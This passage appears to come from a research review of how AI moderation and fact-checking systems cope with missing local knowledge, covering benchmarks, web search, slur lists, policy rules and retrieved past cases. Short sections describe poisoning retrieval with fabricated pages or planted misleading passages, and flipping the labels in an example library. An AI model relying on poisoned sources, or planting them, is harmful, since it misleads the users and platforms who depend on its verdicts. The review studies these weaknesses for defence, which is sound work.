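Without the sensitive prompts, the average drop shrinks from 36.4 points to 7.0, and for Llama 3.3 it disappears. Removing these prompts raises the harmful share to 47%, which accounts for part of the improvement. But the models also flagged many of the sensitive prompts. The harmful share doesn't directly affect how often a model flags prompts counted as safe, and for Llama 3.3 that rate falls from 37.2% to 11.9% when the sensitive prompts are removed.

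Tasawong and colleagues give little weight to the results without sensitive prompts, because they see sensitive prompts as the central challenge of cultural safety. That view is reasonable if the aim is to measure how models handle disputed content, but including these prompts makes the benchmark a poor measure of missing facts, because often no fact would settle the dispute. Some Thai annotators may consider criticism of the royal family safe and others unsafe, even if they all know that the law forbids insulting the family but not criticising it. The appendix shows that annotators agreed strongly on safe and harmful items but much less on sensitive ones.

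The remaining seven points aren't all due to missing facts either. Annotators applied an extra rule that a text must be culturally appropriate for people in the country concerned. The general-purpose models received a list of 14 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, that didn't include this rule. A model could know that a custom was taboo and correctly conclude that breaking it violated none of the 14. Some labels are also questionable. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another safeguard model, traced a substantial share of a sample of errors from five other safety benchmarks to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

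Even with the sensitive prompts removed, Llama Guard 4 still scores 17 points lower on content-generation prompts, so it may have a real weakness on this material. The benchmark can't distinguish a lack of knowledge about the taboos from a failure to classify breaking them as harmful. FanarGuard, a moderation filter for Arabic, was designed around this distinction. *FanarGuard* (2025) argues that matching a community's values is considerably harder than learning facts about its culture.

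In one experiment, Tasawong and colleagues instructed three models to consider a particular country's culture, without supplying any facts about it. On content-generation prompts, the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, rose by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the regional languages. GPT-4o's fell by 0.2 and 1.5, and Llama 3.3's by 0.6 and 2.7. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that naming the culture helps only a model that already has knowledge of it. That is plausible, but without the instruction Gemma-SEA-LION had scored slightly below the ordinary Gemma model of the same size (65.4 against 65.8 in English). If it already had the extra knowledge, its errors on those prompts came from not applying it. Supplying the taboo itself, with an irrelevant custom for comparison, would have separated the two explanations.

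### What a benchmark of missing facts would need

Each item would need a date and a place, because a correct label can become wrong, as it did for the Nigerian election message. Dates would also let researchers compare items from before and after a model's training cutoff, as Guo and colleagues did with Chinese rumours.

The benchmark would also have to record the deciding fact for each item in a sentence, along with its source and the period for which it holds. Without this record, nobody can supply the fact or check whether the label depends on it.

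Harmless items should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. The in-the-wild pairs share a subject, but one prompt is usually respectful and the other hostile, so a model can tell them apart by tone. *Retrieved but Not Read*, a study from outside moderation, has a better design. It collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models' training cutoffs, in areas such as drug approvals, finance and sport, along with control facts that had not changed. It then asked about each changed fact in two versions, which were identical except that one contained the current value and the other the outdated value.

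A stricter version would show the model the same message twice, each time with a different fact about an invented bank. In one copy the bank never sends links, and in the other it routinely does and owns the domain in the message. A model that sees only the message must get one of the two wrong, so its accuracy without the fact is exactly 50%, and memory can't help because the bank doesn't exist. This would measure how well models use local facts, but not how often they lack them.

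Local annotators should judge separately whether the recorded fact is correct and whether the policy forbids the message given that fact. Disagreement about the fact would suggest a poor source, while disagreement about how the policy applies would suggest a dispute about norms. The benchmark should report recall and the false alarm rate as well as AUPRC, so that readers can compare subsets with different shares of harmful items.

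Even a benchmark with all these features could give a misleading estimate of how much error comes from missing facts. If its designers chose only messages that depend on local facts, that choice would make missing knowledge the cause of most errors. To estimate the share in practice, a platform would have to draw a random sample of its own traffic, have local reviewers label it, and run the three conditions on every message its classifier got wrong.

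## Does searching for evidence close the gap?

The most general remedy for a missing fact is to look it up when the message arrives. A search can supply any published fact, however recent. This works well for widely reported news. The chatbots that answered questions about that day's BBC reports did far better with web search than without it. But they were given questions to answer, whereas a moderation system receives only a message and has to work out whether there is anything to look up.

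### From a message to a verdict

Suppose this invented message circulates on the morning of an election: "Polling at Central Primary School has moved to the market hall in the next village." If it is true, it helps people vote, and if it is false, it may stop them. A system that searches for evidence has to complete six steps:

1. **Decide that a check is needed.** The message is polite and threatens nobody, so its tone gives no warning.
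2. **Extract the claim.** The system needs a statement it can check, including details the message leaves out, such as which Central Primary School and which election.
3. **Write a query.** The words, and the language, should match the page that holds the answer.
4. **Retrieve.** The search has to return that page, and the program has to pick out the right passage, because the model reads only a small part of what the search finds.
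5. **Weigh the sources.** An official notice, a party activist's post and the list of polling stations from the last election may all disagree.
6. **Label the message.** The model compares what it has found with the policy.

Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) built most of these steps into Aletheia, a browser extension for checking news. GPT-4 extracts the main claim and writes a query, and Google returns ten results. The program discards any results from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable. A language model then marks each remaining source as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated, and GPT-4 combines these judgements into a verdict with a confidence score. If the score is below 50%, or the evidence is insufficient, the program rewrites the query and tries again, for up to three rounds.

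Aletheia leaves the first step to its user, who chooses the statement to check. Most fact-checking benchmarks supply the claim, so they don't test the first two steps. Even a capable product can fail at those steps. ChatGPT had a search tool but didn't use it when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

### How the losses multiply

Evidence can settle a case only if every step succeeds. Suppose evidence exists for 60% of cases, the search finds it in 80% of those, and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those (the numbers are invented):

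0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.432

Evidence settles 43% of the cases. Out of every 100 cases, 40 have no evidence, the search misses the evidence in 12, and the model misuses it in about five. A perfect model would raise the total only to 48%, and a perfect search engine only to 54%. If the system recognised 90% of the messages that need a check and extracted the right claim from 90% of those, the total would fall to 35%.

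Accuracy figures can hide these losses because the model usually answers the other cases too. If evidence settles a share s of the cases and the model guesses correctly on a share g of the rest, then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

With s at 0.43, a model that guesses right half the time (g = 0.5) scores 72%. If most claims in the test are false and the model tends to answer "false", g might be 0.75, which would raise the score to 86% even though the evidence helps no more than before.

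*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy lost at each stage. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model had to label 100 fact-checked claims from AVeriTeC as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". It judged 65% of the claims correctly when given answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written from their own research, but only 36% when it had to search an archive of web pages instead. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

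For the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, Pavlíček and colleagues traced how far those pages got:

| Stage | Claims with every cited page present | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations cite a web page | 99 | |
| In the archive | 39 | 39% |
| Among the search results | 9 | 23% |
| Among the passages the model read | 6 | 67% |

This count is strict, because another page may contain the same fact and the archive had at least one cited page for 66 of the claims. Still, most of the loss occurred before the model read anything. A stronger model doesn't fix that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on other AVeriTeC claims when a simple search method chose its evidence. Extra searching didn't clearly help either. An agent that planned its own searches got 42% right, compared with 36% for a single search, and made about 11 model calls per claim instead of about one. With only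 100 claims, the difference in accuracy could be chance.

Some errors remained even when the model had complete evidence. In a test on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based collections, the system given ready-made evidence answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these cases the model itself returned that answer, and in 18 an automatic safeguard overruled its verdict. One safeguard ordered an extra review of claims containing words such as "said" or "declared". It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb. The extra review withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the test with identical requests, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed.

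### A moderation test in which search added little

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested web search on moderation itself. In one part of their benchmark, a model must identify every violation in a text, using 12 categories. In the other, the rules depend on the setting, so an ordinary insult is forbidden in shopping reviews but allowed in an esports chat. They ran the Chinese model KIMI-k2 with and without search:

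| Task | Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every violation | Micro-F1 (all categories pooled) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Finding every violation | Macro-F1 (average over categories) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Finding every violation | Share of harmless texts passed | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Applying changing rules | Average F1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Applying changing rules | Average precision | 0.44 | 0.45 |

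Dong and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was applying the policy rather than filling gaps in knowledge, and recommended that large real-time systems leave search off. Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised average F1 under changing rules by 0.03 across six other models, slightly more than search did for KIMI-k2.

For this material they are probably right, but the conclusion doesn't extend far beyond it. The texts come from existing datasets of offensive comments, stereotypes and moral dilemmas, and none of the 12 categories covers fraud, false claims or elections. Most of these texts can probably be judged without any fact that a search could find, since a sexist insult, for example, breaks the rule regardless of current events.

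The benchmark's labelling method could also hide some of the benefit of searching. Three language models labelled each text, and a person decided only when all three disagreed. If none of the models recognised a coded term, they would label the text harmless, and a model that looked up the term and correctly flagged the text would be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues also don't report how often KIMI-k2 used its search tool, so the gain may be small partly because it rarely searched.

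### An index that already contained the answers

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) report a far larger gain in *Toward a Safer Web*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether headlines contained misinformation. It identified 53.26% of 5,000 false headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact without retrieval, and 99.76% with it.

However, the system's index contained only those same 5,000 false headlines. For each test headline, the system retrieved the most similar entry, and Llama checked whether the two covered the same topic. If Llama output yes, the system labeled the test headline false. Llama never had to assess whether a headline was true. The system missed 12 headlines because it failed to match them with their own copies in the index.

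The results for true headlines are more informative, because the index didn't contain them. The system classified 85.25% of the 2,000 true headlines correctly, compared with 68.6% for Llama alone. It wrongly matched the other 295 to false headlines. The index wouldn't contain a new rumour either, so the system might flag one only about as often as it flags a true headline, roughly 15% of the time.

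Matching is still useful for old hoaxes that come back. The system recognised at least 95% of the false headlines even after GPT-4o mini had expanded them into short texts and translated them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. But matching works only if a fact-checker has already checked the story.

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer index of about 811,000 news articles. The index excludes exact copies of the test articles and other articles from the same outlets, so the detector has to compare a story with what other outlets reported.

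Live web search can leak the answers to a test. On statements from PolitiFact, Aletheia's F1 for false items was 0.55 without retrieval and 0.83 with it. Its pipeline, as Sallami and Aïmeur describe it, blocks unreliable sites but not fact-checkers' rulings, so a Google search for an old PolitiFact statement may well return PolitiFact's own verdict. A new rumour wouldn't have a verdict to find.

### Using only evidence from before the claim

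A realistic test would allow only evidence that existed when the claim appeared. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a collection that aims to do this. It excludes results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and limits searches to pages dated before each claim. AVeriTeC was also designed to use earlier evidence, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*. But *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* found that 419 of the 2,232 AVeriTeC answers with a reliable date cited pages published after the claim.

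To measure how much this matters, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* gave Qwen3-14B different sets of evidence for 2,513 AVeriTeC claims with a clear true or false label:

| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Only evidence known to predate the claim | 78.2% |
| All evidence, including later and undated pages | 84.4% |

Evidence seems to raise accuracy by nine points, but only three of those points come from pages that a fact-checker could certainly have read at the time. No such page existed for 54% of the claims. If these pages helped only with the other 46%, they raised accuracy on those claims by about six points.

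The 54% probably overestimates how often no evidence was available, because the researchers couldn't recover a date for many pages and the benchmark includes only the pages its annotators used. But professional fact-checkers chose to investigate these claims and managed to resolve them, and village rumours are likely to have less evidence.

Even when evidence from before the claim exists, it may not help. On QuanTemp++, where only about 4% of the evidence postdates the claim, the same model's F1 stayed roughly constant whether it had all the evidence, only the earlier evidence or none. A small classifier trained on the model's internal representations gained about 0.05 from the earlier evidence, so the pages contained some useful information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

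Systems designed for AVeriTeC gain more from evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence and 72.4% for InFact, which uses GPT-4o with the benchmark's store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used a stricter score, which counted a correct verdict only if the system's evidence was close enough to the annotators' (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner scored 0.33 on 1,000 unseen claims, so it reached the right verdict with adequate evidence for about a third of them. The competition favoured efficient systems built on open models, so a larger model might well have done better.

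### Why local events are harder to look up

In the first hours after an event, a search may find no reliable report. Police disputed the rumours about the Southport attacker the day after the attack. Until then, a search could find people repeating a false name for him but no official correction.

A search that finds nothing is often safer than one that finds something almost relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 claims that annotators judged Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. The system judged 49 of these correctly when it searched a tiny collection of passages, which often contained nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Of its 51 errors with all of Wikipedia, 48 were definite verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because the annotators could have missed a page, but the model seems to have drawn conclusions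 from pages that were only on the same subject. In the polling station case, a model might find the school on a list from the previous election and call the message false.

Language also makes fact-checking less reliable, even when the evidence exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant articles in four languages and counted how often it rejected the claims. The rate was 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. The claims differed between languages, but translating the Greek and Romanian ones into English raised the rates to 64% and 51%, so language explains much of the gap. The model got no credit for answering "not enough evidence", so some of the apparent failures may have been caution. Newer models probably read Romanian better, but that doesn't help when no report exists in any language.

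People can also write false pages for the system to find. *Generative engine optimisation* means structuring a page so that the search tools behind language models rank it highly. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fabricated report that Tim Cook has become chief executive of OpenAI. That report would compete with thousands of genuine pages about OpenAI, but a false page about a village polling station might be the only result.

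In the same multilingual study, Llama's score fell from 80% to 17% when the researcher falsified key details in the most relevant sentences of the English articles. Llama arguably read the articles correctly, since the altered text may no longer have refuted the claim. The system would have to detect that the page was unreliable, because closer reading wouldn't solve this problem.

Tree of Evidence (ToE) is designed to close the gap by running separate searches for background, support and counter-evidence. A model marks each document's position on the claim and its credibility. ToE then estimates how likely the claim is to be true and how strongly the evidence supports that estimate. If the support is weak, it splits the claim into smaller ones, such as who was involved and where it happened, and investigates each.

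Wang and colleagues tested ToE on 200 manipulated items based on false political statements. In half, a model had rewritten the statement to sound more convincing, and in the other half, the researchers had planted misleading passages in the search material. DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own classified 16% correctly. STEEL, an earlier method that searches repeatedly, also scored 16%, while ToE scored 64%. With a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, ToE scored 54%, but a method that only neutralised the emotional wording of each claim, without searching, scored 52%. The results combine both kinds of manipulation, so they don't show how well ToE resists planted passages. Every item was also false, so a system could score well by judging every claim false.

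ToE also relies on Wikipedia and the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which rarely cover local events and are unlikely to have a page about one village's polling station. In a separate test on 30 claims, ToE got 24 right with all its tools and 17 without those two sources.

For a local event, the best available source is often official, but it may be out of date or dishonest. An electoral office may not have updated its list of polling stations, and police may deny a killing by their own officers. ToE's training gives its search agent a bonus for finding an official or authoritative source. That makes sense for most claims, but it could make the system more confident in a false official denial. Published tests of this problem are hard to find.

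### Time and cost

Aletheia takes 8 to 17 seconds to check a claim. The five systems that *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* lists from the AVeriTeC competition took 7 to 54 seconds, and the slowest scored highest. Dong and colleagues say search made KIMI-k2 slower and more expensive, but give no figures.

Someone who has clicked a button to check a story can wait 17 seconds. But a platform checking a million messages a day, at eight seconds each, would need to run about 93 checks at once. Searching for evidence on every message could also add errors, since She and colleagues found that even harmless extra passages can change a safeguard model's verdict.

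A platform would therefore have to search selectively. If it checked 1% of its messages, one check at a time would be enough. But if that 1% included only half the messages that needed a fact, the share that evidence could settle in the earlier example would fall from 43% to about 22%, however good the search was.

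## Do local word lists, rules and past cases close the gap?

A platform can also gather local facts before a message arrives and store them for its classifier, which avoids the delay of a live web search. For the fake DBS text about an expired token, a program could compare the link with a list of the bank's domains. A safeguard model could read in its policy that banks in Singapore do not send clickable links to retail customers. Or a retrieval system could find similar messages that moderators have already judged and show them to the model with the moderators' labels.

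| Form | What it can hold | What it tends to leave out | Who must keep it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched list | Words, domains, phone numbers | The speaker, the target and the meaning in context | Regional staff who know the language |
| Text in the policy | Facts with conditions and exceptions | Anything too minor to earn space in every prompt | Policy writers working with local experts |
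| Retrieved past decisions | Thousands of examples, including ones nobody has turned into a rule | Facts that have changed since the decision | Moderators, who must relabel old cases |

In each form, the knowledge stays correct only if somebody notices when the world changes. One Kenyan word shows what happens when nobody does.

### A slur that had become a political insult

"Tugeges" comes from a verb meaning "to stare in puzzlement" in the language of the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, people used it widely during the 2022 general election to describe Kikuyu voters they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. In January 2024, Meta added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

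Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) explains that before Meta lists a word, regional teams study how people use it locally and collect at least 50 posts containing it. Policy teams then check the evidence against Meta's definition of a slur. Meta currently defines a slur as a word that inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation against people because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity.

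In February 2025, Raila Odinga, a former prime minister from the Luo ethnic group, was running for chairperson of the African Union. A Facebook user posted that Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu and former deputy president, was endorsing him only to become more popular among Luos. Another user mocked Gachagua's statement, saying it was meant for "tugeges", a reference to his supporters. Meta's software detected the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal.

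The Oversight Board selected the case on 3 June 2025 and asked Meta about the word's other meanings. Meta investigated, found that people now also used the word against politicians because of their political role, and took it off the list in July. It restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. The Board decided the case on 9 December, according to Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025).

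The Oversight Board ruled that the word might have qualified as a slur in 2022, but arguably no longer did when Meta listed it and did not when the comment was posted. By then, many Kenyans were using it for anyone, of any ethnicity, who voted out of blind loyalty.

The software had matched a listed word in the right market, and the Board accepted that both the software and the reviewers had followed Meta's guidance, but the list was out of date. Human review didn't help because the moderator worked from the same list. An appeal can catch a misreading of the list, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong entry unless the reviewer has the authority to question it.

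### The case for keeping the word on the list

Meta had good reason to worry about ethnic insults in Kenya, where hate speech contributed to violence that killed 1,200 people after a disputed election. Its view of this word also had some official support. On 18 June 2024, five months after the listing, Samuel Kobia, chairman of the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), said, "This word is hurtful, demeans, and dehumanizes people," as Nairobi Leo reported. The commission had intervened in 95 cases of online hate speech so far that year, according to Wanza's *NCIC warns against rising ethnic hate speech on social media* (2024). A Meta employee reviewing the entry that week could reasonably have kept it. In July 2026, the commission was still warning of rising ethnic incitement ahead of the 2027 election, according to allAfrica's *Digital Posts Carry Same Legal Consequences As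 Public Speeches, NCIC Warns*.

However, Kobia objected to the word as a description of "people who support a certain political side", which is closer to the political meaning than to Meta's ethnic one. The commission never added the word to its hate speech lexicon, and in September 2023 it had denied planning to ban it. People Daily's *NCIC denies reports it will ban 'tugege'* explained the word as a name for ignorant people, recently used for Kenyans who ignored the truth when voting, and didn't mention ethnicity. So a national newspaper had published the political meaning about four months before Meta recorded the ethnic one.

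The Board's ruling on this comment is convincing, but the Board accepted that people could still use the word as an ethnic insult in some circumstances. A list cannot separate those uses from the political ones, so the text-only error floor applies. Listing the word removes political comments, and delisting it lets through ethnic attacks unless another check catches them. Meta allows slurs when people condemn them, report on them or use them about themselves, but political criticism is not among those exceptions. In its 2022 guidance, Meta also told reviewers to lean towards a violation when context was lacking.

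Meta says it audits its lists every year, but it told the Oversight Board that the frequency depends on its resources, including regional expertise. The 2025 audit covering Swahili began only after "tugeges" had come off the list. In an earlier case from Turkey, Meta removed posts containing "İngiliz uşağı" ("servant of the British") that had been viewed more than 1.1 million times. The Board reported that Meta decided the phrase should not have been on its lists only after the Board had identified the cases, although a separate pre-election audit was under way. The Board examines individual appeals, so it can't replace routine upkeep of the lists, but it has urged Meta to consult affected groups and civil society during its audits. In Kenya, such consultation would probably have revealed the political meaning of "tugeges" sooner.

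### Rules that explain code words

A policy can define words as well as list them. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. It contains 6,000 Chinese texts: 1,000 each for gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertising and no violation. The harmful texts came from the records of a large social platform. Three professional annotators checked them, and whenever they found a violation that no existing rule covered, they added a rule or extended an old one.

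The gambling rules explain that "Canada 28" is an online betting game and that "minesweeper" can mean gambling with WeChat's digital red packets, which are gifts of money. They also warn about web addresses ending in ".top" or ".vip". The fraud rules describe callers who pose as police, bank or courier staff, and "free" gifts whose postage the victim has to pay. Under illicit advertising, the annotators listed offers to repair credit records and to pay people for receiving verification codes on their phones.

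Liu and colleagues gave these rules to eight large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging their results by category gives the following F1 scores:

| Category | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Illicit advertising | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Fraud | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pornography | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| No violation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Abuse | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The pattern suggests that the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text. The rules helped a lot with gambling, where they explain jargon, and made no difference to abuse, which is often recognisable without a glossary. The gain on illicit advertising is harder to interpret because some of it came from learning the annotators' labelling convention. They classed fake jobs with high pay as fraud and simple tasks with low pay as illicit advertising, a distinction that a model could not work out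 from knowledge of China alone.

Small models needed more than rules in the prompt. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,000 training examples per category and fine-tuned several versions of Qwen 2.5 on them. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model size (parameters) | Original model, no rules | Original model, rules in prompt | Fine-tuned, examples written without rules | Fine-tuned, examples written with rules |
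|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the small models' scores rose from below 0.5 to 0.7 or more, close to GPT-4o's score with rules (0.78). Only part of that rise comes from the rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on examples written without the rules raised the score to 0.57, and using the rules to write the examples added another 0.20. Both fine-tuned versions had the rules in their prompts, so the small models needed training examples that showed the rules in use as well as the rules themselves. It is still untested whether such a model could apply a rule added after training. If it couldn't, each new code word would require another round of training.

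The benchmark is also an easier test of the rules than a live platform would be. The annotators wrote the rules while reading the pool of texts that the test items came from, so every harmful test item should match a rule, but slang that appears later won't. The harmless items came from a dataset of chatbot answers instead of the platform, so the test barely checks whether a rule about "minesweeper" leads a model to flag people discussing the computer game. That would be the same kind of mistake as removing the Kenyan comment.

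### Local rules in African languages

A policy can also contain guidance for a particular country. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply such policies in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. The test is based on questions by 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six countries, whom Google had recruited for an earlier project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how a chatbot should answer. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it.

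One question is whether a young Nigerian should become a pastor, since pastors seem to be rich. GPT-5's policy forbids presenting the job as a path to quick wealth. It names Nigerian church bodies that can give advice, and requires any guidance on starting a ministry to mention registration and financial accountability. In the conversation that breaks the policy, the chatbot says founding a ministry can be "lucrative", and the model under test has to spot this.

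Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the 15 models:

| Model | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
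| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The English scores are encouraging for anyone who wants to write local knowledge into a policy. Several models applied detailed guidance about Ghana or Malawi almost without error, whether or not they already had the background knowledge. Llama Guard's low score is less informative because the model judges conversations by its own fixed categories.

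Performance dropped sharply in the African languages, even though the policy contained the same guidance. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English. For the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, translating the policy as well as the conversation lowered its score by almost 30 points. If half the conversations break their policies, as the design implies, a program that flagged everything would score 67, well above this model's 52. A platform using this model would do better to leave its policy in English, even for a Yoruba-speaking community.

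Poor translation probably explains some of the drop. Before filtering, the translated Igbo policies averaged 43 out of 100 on an automatic quality score, while the conversations averaged 92. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any pair whose policy or conversation scored below 70, a threshold they chose by having four native speakers check 20 pairs each.

The test had no run without the local rules, so it can't show how much they helped. The rules are also less local than the benchmark's description suggests. African experts wrote the questions, but GPT-5 used those questions to write the rules for answers, and the reported human checks covered the translations. If GPT-5 had made a mistake about Ugandan law, the mistake would have become part of the policy, and a model would have scored well by enforcing it.

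### Adding examples instead of retraining

Moderators make thousands of decisions that nobody ever turns into rules. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, described an early way for a language model to use them, developed at Meta. Their library held 7,050 prompts, roughly half safe and half unsafe, each with a label and a short explanation. For a new prompt, the system works as follows:

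1. A program converts the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the two safe and two unsafe examples with the closest embeddings.
3. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B reads the prompt with these four examples and labels it.

A moderator can correct the system by adding an example, which takes effect within minutes or hours. When Chen and colleagues tested this on prompts unlike the training data, adding 1,691 examples to the original library raised AUPRC from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. However, the new examples came from the same two collections as the test prompts, and every safe item in the main collection was an ordinary photo caption. The model may therefore have learned to treat captions as safe, which is easier than learning what a new slur means.

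In another experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library of examples. The model then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the harmless prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the harmful ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. This difference complicates upkeep of the library, because a mistaken "unsafe" label can easily lead the model to flag similar messages, while a "safe" label meant to correct an old judgement may have little effect.

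### Letting past cases vote

*CaseLaw*, a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, makes the final decision without a language model (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). One model extracts the main claim and the most suspicious phrases from a post, and another converts them into an embedding. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar past cases. Each case votes for its label only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. The post receives the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies.

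Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then changed the policy to exempt some posts, such as factual accounts of one person's behaviour that didn't generalise about a whole sex. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts without altering their text. CaseLaw's recall, averaged over the four levels, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. Class-RAG's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%, and an ordinary fine-tuned model's from 76.6% to 65.6%.

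These figures are good evidence for updating a library, but weaker evidence for CaseLaw's voting method. Lu and colleagues updated the labels in CaseLaw's library after the policy change, but don't report doing the same for Class-RAG, whose library is also editable. A system with 78.6% recall that ignored the change and got all the relabelled posts wrong would score about 63%. Class-RAG's 66.1% is close to this, so it may have been working mostly from the old labels.

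The update also required many new labels. The library held up to 40,000 cases, so if the new exemptions affected a fifth of them, up to about 8,000 needed relabeling. In this test, moderators had already supplied the new labels. For a live platform, Lu and colleagues propose finding the affected cases by keyword and similarity, then having moderators inspect them and correct the labels.

The number and variety of past cases matter too. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but 64.0% with 1,000. It fell to 69.5% when three quarters of the 40,000 were near-duplicates of other cases. It fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because common labels can win votes just by having more cases. A platform with a few hundred reports from a Kenyan county can't collect tens of thousands of varied cases on one subject in one language, as Xiaohongshu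 can.

### Why a similar case can mislead

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what past cases add. They tested Jev and Laya, two fast models that read instructions in ordinary language but return only a label or probability. Each model judged posts on their own, then again with the five most similar labelled posts.

Their main measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike AUPRC, it has a fixed chance level of 0.5.

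| Test | Jev alone | Jev with past cases | Laya alone | Laya with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| ModerationBench (unsafe Bluesky posts) | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |

On OLID, the same past cases that improved Jev's ranking made Laya's much worse. With them, Laya flagged far more posts, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which models favoured whichever label was most common or came last in the examples they were given, and something similar may have happened here. A platform should therefore test its own model with and without past cases before relying on them.

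Even a model that interprets past cases well can go wrong, because retrieval finds messages with similar content, and the deciding fact may not be in the content. A fake DBS text may be the closest match for a genuine text from a bank abroad that does send links. The fake would then count as evidence of fraud, although the fact that made it fraudulent doesn't apply to the other bank. Past cases can also become outdated when the facts behind them change. If Meta had stored its "tugeges" removals in a case library, they would have kept counting as evidence for removing new comments after the word was delisted, until someone found and relabelled them.

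Past cases are also scarce where local knowledge matters most. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev on Reddit comments, where it had to identify which of a community's own rules a comment broke, if any. In the six largest communities in the test, adding past cases to the written rules raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 67.5%. Across all communities, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 56.4%, on a test where always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. One likely reason is that the retrieved cases often contained no example of the rule the comment broke. They included such an example for 52% of the comments that broke civility rules, but for only 8% of those that broke rules about location.

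## Does training on local data close the gap?

Word lists, rules and past cases give a model more information without changing the model itself. A platform can also fine-tune the model on labelled messages from the community it serves. Developers have tried this for Taiwan, Singapore, Southeast Asia and ten African languages, mostly with large gains, but it is harder to tell whether their models learned any local facts.

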